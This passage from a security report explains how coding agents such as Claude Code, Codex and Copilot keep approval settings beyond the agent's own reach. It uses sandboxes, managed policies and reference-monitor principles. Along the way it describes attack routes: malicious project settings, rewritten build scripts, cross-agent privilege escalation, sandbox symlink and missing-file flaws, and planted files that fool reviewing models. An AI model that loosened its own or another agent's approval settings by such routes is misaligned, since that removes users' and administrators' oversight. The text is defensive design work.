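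The local settings file holds the user's own standing approvals, so its allow rules normally apply without waiting for the user to trust the folder. But the file sits inside the project folder, and Adversa AI warns that a malicious project can include one. Claude Code therefore checks whether Git tracks the file. Anthropic explains that if it does, the allow rules wait until the user trusts the folder, because the file probably came with the project. The ban on starting in auto or bypass mode also covers the local file.

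VS Code goes further by not passing workspace approval settings to its local Agent Host, the process that runs its newer agent sessions. A project's settings file therefore can't add approval rules for these sessions, even if the user trusts the project. The older Local harness still supports approvals stored with a workspace in some cases. Microsoft plans to remove that harness in February 2027, and until then the protection depends on which kind of session the user starts.

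### A project that asks for auto-approve mode

Suppose a user has set Claude Code to start in Manual mode, in which it asks before most risky actions. They download a project whose shared settings file specifies bypass mode and contains two rules. There are no managed, command-line or local settings, and the user opens the project in a terminal with a current version of Claude Code.

| Setting | User's file | Project's file | Result |
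|---|---|---|---|
| Starting mode | Manual | Bypass | Manual |
| Allow without asking | The code-style check | The test command | The code-style check, and the test command once the user trusts the folder |
| Always ask | Nothing | Publishing code | Claude Code asks before publishing code |
| Deny | Reading the password file | Nothing | Claude Code does not read the password file |

Shared project settings normally override user settings, but Claude Code discards the project's mode because it doesn't accept that value from a project file. It combines the project's lists with the user's, so the project adds one permission and one restriction, and the user's ban stays in place.

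The session starts in Manual mode here because, according to Anthropic, a barred request for bypass mode always leads to Manual, whatever mode the user chose. A user who had chosen `acceptEdits` would also get Manual in this project, which is the safer of the two modes.

Claude Code handles a project's barred auto mode setting differently. It ignores the setting and uses its built-in default, again without returning to the user's own choice. Since version 2.1.283, that default has been auto mode for interactive terminal sessions, so the session would apparently start in auto mode even if the user had chosen Manual, although the classifier would still review risky actions. Anthropic does not discuss this combination, and its troubleshooting advice describes a session in this situation starting in Manual, so the result is uncertain.

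Claude Code's VS Code extension avoids this problem by not reading the project's files when it chooses a conversation's starting mode. The user's choice applies unless an administrator or a command-line setting overrides it.

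## Keeping approval settings outside the agent's writable scope

In the Copilot, Kiro and OpenClaw flaws, the agent could change something that decided whether it had to ask a person. One condition rules out all three. Let W be the agent's writable scope, which is everything it can change without a fresh human decision, including through programs it starts. Let P be everything that determines whether the agent must ask. W and P must not overlap:

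W ∩ P = ∅

The letters W and P are shorthand introduced here, not standard terms.

A decision counts as fresh only if a person makes it about that particular change, before the change takes effect. Trusting a folder last month doesn't count, and neither does pressing "keep" on an edit the editor has already applied. W also includes files the agent could create but hasn't yet.

P includes the approval setting, the setting that selects the mode, the list of protected files and the program that carries out the check. Cursor's 2026 flaw, for example, let an agent replace its sandbox's helper program without changing any setting. MCP configuration belongs in P if the product starts any command named there without asking the user. In one agent in the KAIST study, the harness used a value in the model's own tool call to decide whether to ask the user. Part of P was therefore in the model's output,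 so no file protection could have satisfied the condition.

Keeping approval settings outside the agent's writable scope limits what the agent can change, so a developer can check the restriction without predicting what the model will do. The restriction applies equally whether an attempted change comes from planted text, a mistake or the agent's own initiative. It does not cover malware that reached the machine by another route.

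### A project with six files

Suppose an agent keeps its configuration in a project's `.agent` folder. It can edit files in the project without asking, and the user has given it standing permission to run the build script, which packs the program into an archive for release. Any other command needs approval.

The table shows which set each file belongs to under three designs. The first has no protection. In the second, the vendor blocks the agent's editing tool from the `.agent` folder. In the third, the vendor also runs commands in a sandbox, where they can write to the rest of the project but cannot change `.agent` or reach the network.

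| File | No protection | Editing tool blocked | Commands also sandboxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `app.py`, the program | W | W | W |
| `test_app.py`, its tests | W | W | W |
| `README.md`, the documentation | W | W | W |
| `build.sh`, the build script | W and P | W and P | W |
| `.agent/settings.json`, the approval settings | W and P | W and P | P |
| `.agent/mcp.json`, the MCP servers | W and P | W and P | P |

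With no protection, the agent can edit its approval settings. Blocking the editing tool from changing them stops direct edits, but the agent can still edit the build script and then run it under the user's standing permission. The script runs with the user's rights, so it can change both files in `.agent`. Moving those files to the user's home folder would not prevent this, because the script could write there too.

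The build script is in P under the first two designs. Anything the agent writes into it runs without a prompt, including commands that would otherwise need approval. In the sandbox, the script can do only what the agent could already do without asking, so its contents no longer affect whether the agent must ask. The agent can still repair the build script, which is ordinary work for a coding agent, but it cannot reach the two configuration files.

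The user could instead withdraw the standing permission and approve each build, but they would have to read the script every time to know what they were approving.

### Roots in computer security

Computer scientists set out the ideas behind this condition in the 1970s. James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, describes a reference monitor. This mechanism checks each attempt by a program to use a file or other resource against a record of what that program may do. It must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

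In a coding agent, the harness has this role when it determines whether an action needs approval. The approval settings are its record of permissions, so protecting the harness's code achieves little if the agent can edit the settings. The 2025 Copilot flaw violated Anderson's first requirement. VS Code's later check for sensitive files violated the second because it did not cover newly created files. A language model that reviews actions cannot meet the third, since nobody can test its response to every possible text.

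In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder call the second requirement complete mediation, which means that the system must check every access to every object. They also advise designers to base access on explicit permission, so that the system refuses any case they forgot. OpenClaw's permitted-key list follows that advice.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, applies the principle of complete mediation to AI in its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications. It advises developers to have the system that carries out an action check authorisation, instead of relying on the model to decide whether the action is allowed.

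Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) comes closest to the W and P condition. Biba gives every program and file an integrity level, which reflects how much people can rely on it. Under his strict policy, a program may not write to a file at a higher level or read one at a lower level. An agent that reads web pages and strangers' bug reports belongs at a low level and its approval settings at a high one, so it may not change them.

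The rule on reading is harder to apply because it would bar an agent from reading web pages ranked below it, which would make the agent useless for much of its work. The W and P condition avoids this problem by treating the agent as unreliable from the start, whatever it has read.

However, Biba's rule on reading also covers a danger that the condition does not. If the agent writes a build script and the user runs it in an ordinary terminal, the script has the user's full rights and can change the approval settings, even though the agent did not start it. OpenAI's *Permissions*, which documents the company's coding agent Codex, advises users to treat changes to scripts, build steps and shell start-up files as sensitive, because other tools or people may later run them outside the sandbox.

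### Enforcement by the operating system

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains how permission rules differ from a sandbox. Claude Code decides whether to allow a command before it runs, based on the command's text and, in auto mode, a classifier's judgement. In a sandbox, the operating system restricts the process while it runs, so the restrictions hold even if the command does more than its name suggests.

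The limit also applies to any program the process starts. According to OpenAI, every command in Codex starts inside the sandbox, and all its descendant processes stay there. A build script therefore cannot get around the limit by starting a second program to make the change.

A sandbox still has to let the agent work on the project. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a default in which Codex can write to the workspace and temporary folders but has no network access. The `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders inside the workspace stay read-only, along with everything in them. The `.codex` folder can hold Codex configuration for the project.

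On Linux, Codex uses bubblewrap, a program that gives a process its own view of the disk. OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026) describes how Codex builds that view in layers:

1. It makes the whole disk read-only.
2. It makes the workspace and any other permitted folders writable.
3. It makes the protected folders inside them read-only again.

A program in this sandbox can read `.codex`, but the operating system blocks any attempt to change it, so the harness does not need to detect the attempt from the command's text.

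The first two layers follow Saltzer and Schroeder's advice, because a folder nobody thought about stays read-only. The third layer is a list of exceptions, which can become outdated, as Roo Code's did. Codex and Claude Code need this layer because they both read some configuration from the project. A vendor that kept all its approval settings outside the workspace would not need it to protect them.

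Codex and Claude Code treat `.git` differently. Codex makes the whole folder read-only, and if `.git` is only a pointer to a folder elsewhere, it protects that folder too. Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox makes an exception for linked worktrees, which are extra working copies that share one repository. Commands can write to the shared `.git` folder so that the agent can commit its work, but they can't write to the hooks or the `config` file there. This narrower rule leaves the agent freer to use Git, but it depends on Anthropic having identified every file in the folder that can cause a command to run.

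Not every user has this protection. OpenAI says Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and on Windows it is available only through Windows Subsystem for Linux. Microsoft labels VS Code's sandbox a preview on macOS and Linux and experimental on Windows.

Products also differ in what they do when the sandbox fails. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, for example because a component is missing, commands run without it unless the user or an administrator has set `sandbox.failIfUnavailable`. On macOS, Codex refuses to run a command if the system cannot enforce the chosen policy. Refusing is safer for approval settings, because a user who has turned on the sandbox may have stopped watching individual commands.

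### Settings files that do not exist yet

Many projects have no agent settings file until someone needs one. If the harness would read such a file, its path should be protected before the file exists. A sandbox that protects only existing files leaves that path writable by the agent.

Claude Code's Linux sandbox once failed to protect `.claude/settings.json` if the file did not exist at start-up. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-25725 Detail*, published in the US National Vulnerability Database on 6 February 2026, the sandbox made `.claude/settings.local.json` read-only but left the folder containing it writable. Malicious code inside the sandbox could therefore create `.claude/settings.json` and add hooks that would run outside the sandbox when the user next started Claude Code. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2. GitHub, which issued the record, rated the flaw's severity at 7.7 out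 of 10.

The attack did not need to change an approval setting. Claude Code runs the commands named in hooks without asking, so hooks belong in P for the same reason as MCP configuration. Anthropic states that Claude Code reloads permissions and hooks mid-session when a settings file changes. But a hook that runs at the start of a session takes effect later, so a user who noticed something odd and restarted the program would have triggered it.

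Codex had a similar gap. If a project had no `.codex` folder, the agent could create one and write a configuration file in it without approval, although later changes required it. OpenAI closed the gap on macOS and Linux on 26 March 2026, about seven weeks after the Claude Code record appeared. OpenAI's June documentation still describes `.codex` as read-only "when it exists as a directory", which understates the protection.

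Protecting a path that doesn't exist is easier on macOS than on Linux. OpenAI explains that Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, accepts a rule about a path whether or not anything is there. Bubblewrap, the Linux sandbox, needs something on the disk to cover. Codex can cover a missing path with the system's null device, but this may leave a placeholder visible outside the sandbox. A placeholder named `.git` can change which directory Git treats as the start of a repository. On Linux, Codex therefore protects a missing `.codex` but does not automatically protect a missing `.git` or `.agents`.

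If the sandbox makes the user's whole home folder read-only, a sandboxed program cannot create a missing settings file there.

### Read-only settings and confirmation prompts

A confirmation prompt can also satisfy the condition. If the harness catches every attempt to change the setting, and the user sees the real change before it happens, the agent can change the setting only through a fresh human decision, so the setting is outside W. But the agent can ask again after a refusal, and a user who has answered thirty prompts that afternoon may agree to the next one without reading it. If the setting is read-only and the agent has no way to ask for an exception, a careless answer cannot loosen it.

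A prompt protects the file only if the harness recognises every route to it, and the gaps in VS Code's and Cursor's checks show how easily a vendor can miss one. A sandbox applies the same limit to every command, but if that limit has a mistake in it, every program in the sandbox can exploit the gap and the user sees no prompt, as in CVE-2026-25725.

Read-only settings are less convenient, since a user who wants the agent to add an MCP server or tighten a rule has to make the change personally. The inconvenience matters less for approval settings than for other protected files, because the harness can save the user's choices from its own dialog, as Kiro's harness does.

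Developers have good reasons to ask an agent to edit other configuration, such as the tasks in a project's `.vscode` folder. For those files, prompting the user for approval works better than blocking edits, and Kiro now does this.

### Two agents in one project

Suppose a developer uses two agents in the same project. Neither can edit its own settings, but each can edit the other's as ordinary project files. Each agent satisfies the condition when considered alone. But if planted text misleads agent A, agent A can loosen agent B's approval settings. Agent B can then act without asking, and it can loosen agent A's settings in turn.

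The programmer Simon Willison (2025) discusses this attack, which Johann Rehberger had described and named, in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*. Willison observed that sensible agents could no longer change their own settings, but that running several agents in the same environment, such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, brought the problem back. Rehberger considered the attack possible with the tools and default settings of September 2025.

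MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists modifying an agent's configuration as a separate technique. According to its entry, such a change can outlast a single agent and affect every agent that shares the configuration.

For agents that share a machine, the condition therefore has to apply to the group:

(W<sub>A</sub> ∪ W<sub>B</sub>) ∩ (P<sub>A</sub> ∪ P<sub>B</sub>) = ∅

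In words, nothing that either agent can change may affect whether either of them must ask.

A vendor can try to meet this condition by protecting other agents' folders as well as its own. Codex's documented defaults do not make `.claude` or `.vscode` read-only, but users can add folders to the protected set. An example in OpenAI's documentation adds `.devcontainer`, which holds editor and container settings. Claude Code's `sandbox.filesystem.denyWrite` setting serves the same purpose. But new agents use new file names, and each vendor would have to keep track of those used by every other vendor.

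It would be simpler if every agent kept its approval settings outside the project and wrote only inside it. No agent could then change another's settings, and no vendor would need a list of its competitors' files. But this works only if every agent does it, because a single agent without a sandbox could run a command that changes the others' settings in the home folder.

Running each agent in its own container avoids that dependence, as long as the containers do not share a writable folder that holds settings. Willison concluded that he should make a habit of running such tools in a locked-down container.

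### Where separation falls short

The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex cover commands but not every other part of the agent. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's file tools run outside its sandbox and follow permission rules instead, while hooks and local MCP servers run outside it with the user's full access. An MCP server that gives the agent a tool for writing files can extend W beyond the sandbox. Codex's permission profiles also don't cover MCP servers or connections to other apps.

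To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program. This limits damage to the rest of the computer, but it does not by itself separate the agent from settings stored inside the same container.

OpenAI publishes an example container for Codex that keeps the agent's configuration in persistent storage. If a user turns off Codex's own sandbox inside that container, an altered setting could carry over into later sessions. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex login, and recommends this setup only for trusted projects.

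Even with a sandbox, W can grow as the user saves approvals. In Claude Code, a rule that allows edits to a folder also lets sandboxed commands write there. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside the sandbox. In Manual mode, the user normally sees a prompt that identifies the command as unsandboxed, but a saved rule that allows the command also approves the retry without a prompt.

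Users can turn off these second attempts by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could turn them back on.

Claude Code also has a list of commands that run outside the sandbox from the start, for tools that do not work inside it. Anthropic warns against entries that cover a script in the project folder, because the agent can rewrite the script and then run it with the user's full access. One such entry would reopen the build-script route in the six-file example.

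Anthropic warns that turning off the sandbox's file limits while commands run without approval could let a command change the user's own Claude Code settings and widen its access on the next run. The approval settings must therefore stay outside the agent's writable scope after every change to the permissions, and checking this only at installation is not enough.

Planted text can also affect which rules the agent proposes. In *From Approval to Abuse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to get Claude Code and Codex to request overly broad lasting rules in 58 of 100 test cases. The researchers assumed that the user would approve the rules and did not test this.

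The boundary can also have defects. OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp*, published on 21 April 2026, describes a flaw that let programs inside Claude Code's sandbox create symbolic links that led to writes outside the workspace. A home folder meant to be out of reach was therefore potentially in W. The record lists the flaw's severity as 10.0 under one version of the scoring system and 7.7 under a newer one.

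Some modes let a model approve requests to leave the sandbox. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier judges commands that the agent wants to retry outside the sandbox. Codex users can choose to send such requests to a reviewing model, which OpenAI instructs to look for lasting damage to security, among other dangers. Either model can stop a bad request, but a model's approval is not a fresh human decision, so any setting that the agent could change with that approval is in W.

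A reviewing model can also fail even if no settings are changed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* describes a July 2026 test in which the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, used planted project files to get malicious code past the automatic review in Claude Code and Codex.

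## Settings that only an administrator can change

An administrator can store approval settings where neither a project nor an ordinary user can change them. The harness gives these managed settings priority over the user's and the project's values. If the agent runs with an ordinary user's rights, the operating system stops it from editing the managed settings, so they can meet the W and P condition even when commands run without a sandbox. This protection applies only to settings the administrator has locked, and only in products that enforce the lock.

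### Where products keep managed settings

Most products accept managed settings from three kinds of place:

- a file in a system folder, such as `/etc/claude-code/managed-settings.json` for Claude Code on Linux
- a device-management policy, which a company's management software writes to the machine-wide part of the Windows registry (Windows's central store of settings) or installs on a Mac as a configuration profile
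- a server, from which the product downloads the policy after the user signs in

Microsoft's *Centrally manage VS Code settings with policies* tells administrators to make root, the account with full control of the machine, the owner of VS Code's policy file on Linux. Other users can read the file but not change it, so a build script that the agent runs with the user's rights cannot loosen the policy.

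A server policy keeps the original policy file off the developer's machine. For GitHub Copilot, that file is in an organisation's `.github-private` repository, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026). Anyone who can commit to the repository's default branch can change the policy. If an administrator opens the repository with a coding agent, the policy file is in the agent's workspace.

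### Controls that forbid auto-approve mode

| Product | Control | Where the administrator sets it | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | `permissions.disableBypassPermissionsMode` | System file, device policy or the organisation's repository | Modes that approve everything |
| VS Code | `ChatToolsAutoApprove`, set to false | Device policy, or `/etc/vscode/policy.json` on Linux | The global approval switch and saved tool approvals |
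| Claude Code | `permissions.disableBypassPermissionsMode` | System file, device policy or server | Bypass mode |
| OpenAI Codex | `allowed_approval_policies` and `allowed_sandbox_modes` | System file, macOS profile or OpenAI's server | Any approval policy or sandbox mode not on the lists |
| Gemini CLI | `security.disableYoloMode` | System file | YOLO mode |
| Gemini CLI | Strict Mode | Google's management console | YOLO mode |

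GitHub introduced its control on 17 June 2026 in *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026). In July, GitHub documented that the first version blocked `--yolo` and `--allow-all`, two options for starting Copilot CLI without prompts, but not narrower options such as `--allow-all-tools` and `--allow-all-paths`. Users could therefore still turn off many of the approval prompts.

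GitHub's later reference page, *Enterprise managed settings*, states that none of these options works once an administrator sets the ban. It doesn't identify the first release that blocks them all, so an old copy of Copilot CLI may not enforce the full ban.

VS Code's `ChatToolsAutoApprove` policy prevents users from turning on the switch that the 2025 Copilot flaw exploited. According to Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*, the policy also limits tool confirmations to one-time approval and stops VS Code from applying approvals that developers saved earlier. Microsoft describes this policy as separate from the settings for a session's permission level. To forbid both the global switch and "Allow all", an administrator should therefore set both controls.

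Even when an administrator forbids bypass mode in Claude Code, users can still save broad rules that remove most approval prompts. A second managed setting, `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from the user's and project's files and from the command line. The organisation then has to write every rule its developers need.

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes a requirements file for Codex in which an administrator lists the approval policies and sandbox modes users may choose, instead of banning specific ones. Leaving "never" off the list of approval policies and full access off the list of sandbox modes also blocks `--yolo`. If a user's setting conflicts with the file, Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies the user. As with OpenClaw's permitted-key list, a mode that OpenAI adds later stays unavailable until an administrator permits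 it.

OpenAI has a separate file for managed defaults, which users can change during a session. On Windows, that file is in the user's home folder, where an unsandboxed agent could edit it. A ban belongs in the requirements file, which is in a system folder.

Google's *Gemini CLI for the enterprise* recommends that organisations ban YOLO mode. Google's *Enterprise Admin Controls* describes a server-side equivalent, Strict Mode, which is on by default. These controls now mainly concern organisations, because Google is moving individual users to another product. Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) reports this move and says that enterprise customers and people with paid API keys can keep Gemini CLI.

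### Approval by a model or a saved rule

Forbidding auto-approve mode does not guarantee that a person makes each decision. In Copilot, the ban leaves Assisted permissions available, so a language model can still approve actions unless the administrator also sets `disableAssistedPermissionsMode`. Claude Code has a separate `disableAutoMode` setting. In Codex, an administrator can permit or require automatic review.

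GitHub offers a stricter control for particular actions, a managed "ask" rule that requires fresh approval each time. Bypass mode, hooks and earlier approvals cannot satisfy it. An organisation could require approval for publishing code while letting the agent run tests freely. In VS Code, these rules cover only Copilot sessions that use Agent Host.

Copilot's managed settings can also limit which MCP servers run. GitHub advises matching a server by its command or web address rather than its name, because whoever configures the server chooses the name.

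A locked setting can still depend on something the agent can change. Microsoft warns administrators not to point Copilot's policy hooks at scripts in the workspace, because the agent could rewrite those scripts and the hooks run outside the session's sandbox.

### Agents that a policy does not cover

VS Code can run Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents as well as Copilot, but the Anthropic and OpenAI harnesses cannot enforce Copilot's managed settings. Microsoft therefore disables both agents by default when those settings apply. Even an empty list of permission rules triggers this.

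The default prevents users from avoiding the policy by picking another agent from a menu. It can also inconvenience an organisation that wanted to manage only plugins, because the plugin settings can disable the two agents too. Developers cannot restore access through their own settings.

From VS Code 1.147, an administrator can permit either agent by listing it in `vscode.allowedHarnesses`. Microsoft warns that the permitted agent then runs without Copilot's managed permission, sandbox, MCP and plugin controls.

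An administrator may also be able to restrict VS Code's Claude agent by deploying Claude Code's managed settings. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* states that sessions built on Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for developers, read these settings, and Microsoft describes the Claude agent as using that toolkit. However, neither company describes using the settings with VS Code's agent.

The same policy can also have different effects in Copilot's own harnesses. According to Microsoft's policy reference, a tool marked false under `ChatToolsEligibleForAutoApproval` always requires confirmation, but Microsoft's guide for administrators says this is true only in the older Local harness. In the Copilot harness, the policy removes "Allow all" from the session's menu, but Assisted permissions or a saved session approval can still approve the tool.

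Microsoft advises administrators to try a harmless action that the policy should block, because a diagnostic report can show the right value even if some harnesses don't enforce it. Sessions in a separate worktree are worth testing, since the VS Code documentation says they always use "Allow all".

### Policies that do not arrive or take effect

Server policies depend on a successful download. If Codex cannot fetch its requirements and has no valid saved copy, it continues without that layer of policy. By default, Claude Code also starts without waiting for the server. Claude Code and Copilot both have a setting, `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`, that requires a fresh download at startup. This is safer for approval settings, but developers may be unable to use the agent when the network or server is down.

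Claude Code also keeps a copy of the server policy on the developer's machine. Anthropic says an edit to this copy lasts only until the next successful download, and Claude Code checks the server hourly. These downloads limit how long an edit can stay in effect, but they don't prevent someone from making one.

Whether a server policy applies can also depend on how a developer connects. Claude Code does not fetch the server policy if an environment variable (a value that programs inherit when they start) sends its requests to a service other than Anthropic's own. GitHub applies its server policy to users licensed through the organisation's account. By contrast, GitHub's *Deploy managed Copilot settings via MDM in VS Code and CLI* (2026) explains that policies stored on the device apply however a developer signs in.

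Gemini CLI's system file has a similar gap. Google warns that a user can set an environment variable to make the program read a different file. It suggests a wrapper, a small script that sets the correct file location before starting Gemini CLI, and says this makes a bypass "significantly more difficult". The wrapper does not help if someone starts the original program directly. Google prefers its server-side controls, which it says users cannot override locally.

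Two valid policies can also conflict. Suppose a company's device-management software forbids bypass mode in Claude Code, and another team later uses Anthropic's console to set only a default model. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy, which here is the console. It ignores the other sources except for a few settings, and Anthropic does not list the ban on bypass mode among them. The second team could therefore lift the ban by accident, and Claude Code would show no warning.

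Since version 2.1.242, administrators can set Claude Code to combine its managed sources, in which case it applies the strictest value for this ban. Copilot does this by default for its own ban.

A misspelt value can also have different effects. Copilot CLI treats an unrecognised value for the bypass ban as "disable". Claude Code applies a strict fallback for some invalid settings, but Anthropic's list of them doesn't include this ban, so Claude Code would drop the invalid value and report the error.

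### The user's part of the Windows registry

On Windows, Claude Code's lowest-ranked source of managed settings is in the current user's part of the registry (HKCU). Anthropic provides it for organisations that cannot write to the machine-wide part, and describes it as writable by the user. An agent with that user's rights could therefore remove a ban stored there.

Claude Code normally uses this source only if no higher one supplies a policy, so setting a machine-wide policy normally makes Claude Code ignore it. Without one, this source could be worse than having no managed settings, because Claude Code treats its values as managed and a loosened approval setting there could override the user's own choice. Anthropic does not report an attack of this kind.

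Administrators can check which source is in force with Claude Code's `/status` command, which shows "HKCU" when the policy comes from the user's registry.

### Developers who administer their own machines

Anthropic and Google both acknowledge that a user with administrator rights can edit managed files. This is a gap for a company, because its policy is supposed to bind the developer. An individual developer usually wants to restrict the agent but keep the ability to change the settings. Managed settings can achieve this if the agent does not have the developer's administrator rights.

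On Linux and macOS, a program normally needs the developer's password to obtain administrator rights. If the developer puts a managed settings file in the system folder, an agent started later without those rights cannot change it. Claude Code reads such a file without device-management software, and Microsoft lets people install VS Code's policies by hand on a single machine.

Letting only an administrator change the approval settings takes the least effort of the options and doesn't change how the developer normally works. It fails if the developer runs the agent as root, has turned off the password requirement, or enters the password because the agent asked for it. It also protects only the locked settings, so a misled agent can still reach the developer's other files unless something else restricts it.

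A developer can run the agent in a separate account without administrator rights. Ordinary file permissions can then keep it away from documents and login keys in the developer's main account. But the agent's user settings are in the account where it runs, so it can still change them. The separate account protects approval settings only if a managed file also locks them. The developer must also share the project between the two accounts, and any other folder shared between them becomes available to the agent.

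A container can keep the agent away from most of the computer, but the agent may run as root inside it and be able to rewrite a managed settings file stored there. The developer can avoid this by running the agent as an ordinary user or by mounting the file read-only from outside the container.

The container may also lack the computer's policy. Anthropic describes a comparable case in Cowork, an agent feature of its desktop app. When an organisation requires Cowork to run in a full virtual machine, the device's managed settings are not present inside the virtual machine.

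Containers can also have more of the developer's access than expected. Microsoft advises against global auto-approval even in Codespaces and Dev Containers, two of its container-based environments, because they receive the user's keys. A developer who wants to use auto-approve mode there should first remove any keys the task doesn't need.

Running the agent on a remote machine separates it most strongly from the developer's own files, provided that machine cannot access them. OpenAI runs Codex's cloud tasks in isolated containers that cannot reach the developer's computer. Before the agent starts, Codex removes the secrets that the developer supplied for setup and, by default, turns off the network access it used to install the project's dependencies.

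Local approval settings may not apply when the agent runs on a remote machine. VS Code keeps separate approvals for remote sessions and does not send the developer's local settings to the remote machine. An approval saved in a remote session therefore cannot loosen the local settings, but a strict local rule does not protect the remote session. Similarly, Claude Code sessions hosted by Anthropic do not read the device's policy and need one from the server.

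The same precautions apply to a remote machine that the developer administers. An agent running as root can change that machine's policy, and any login keys stored there may give it access to other systems. Renting a disposable machine for a single task limits how long a changed setting can last, but the developer still has to review the code before running it on their own computer.
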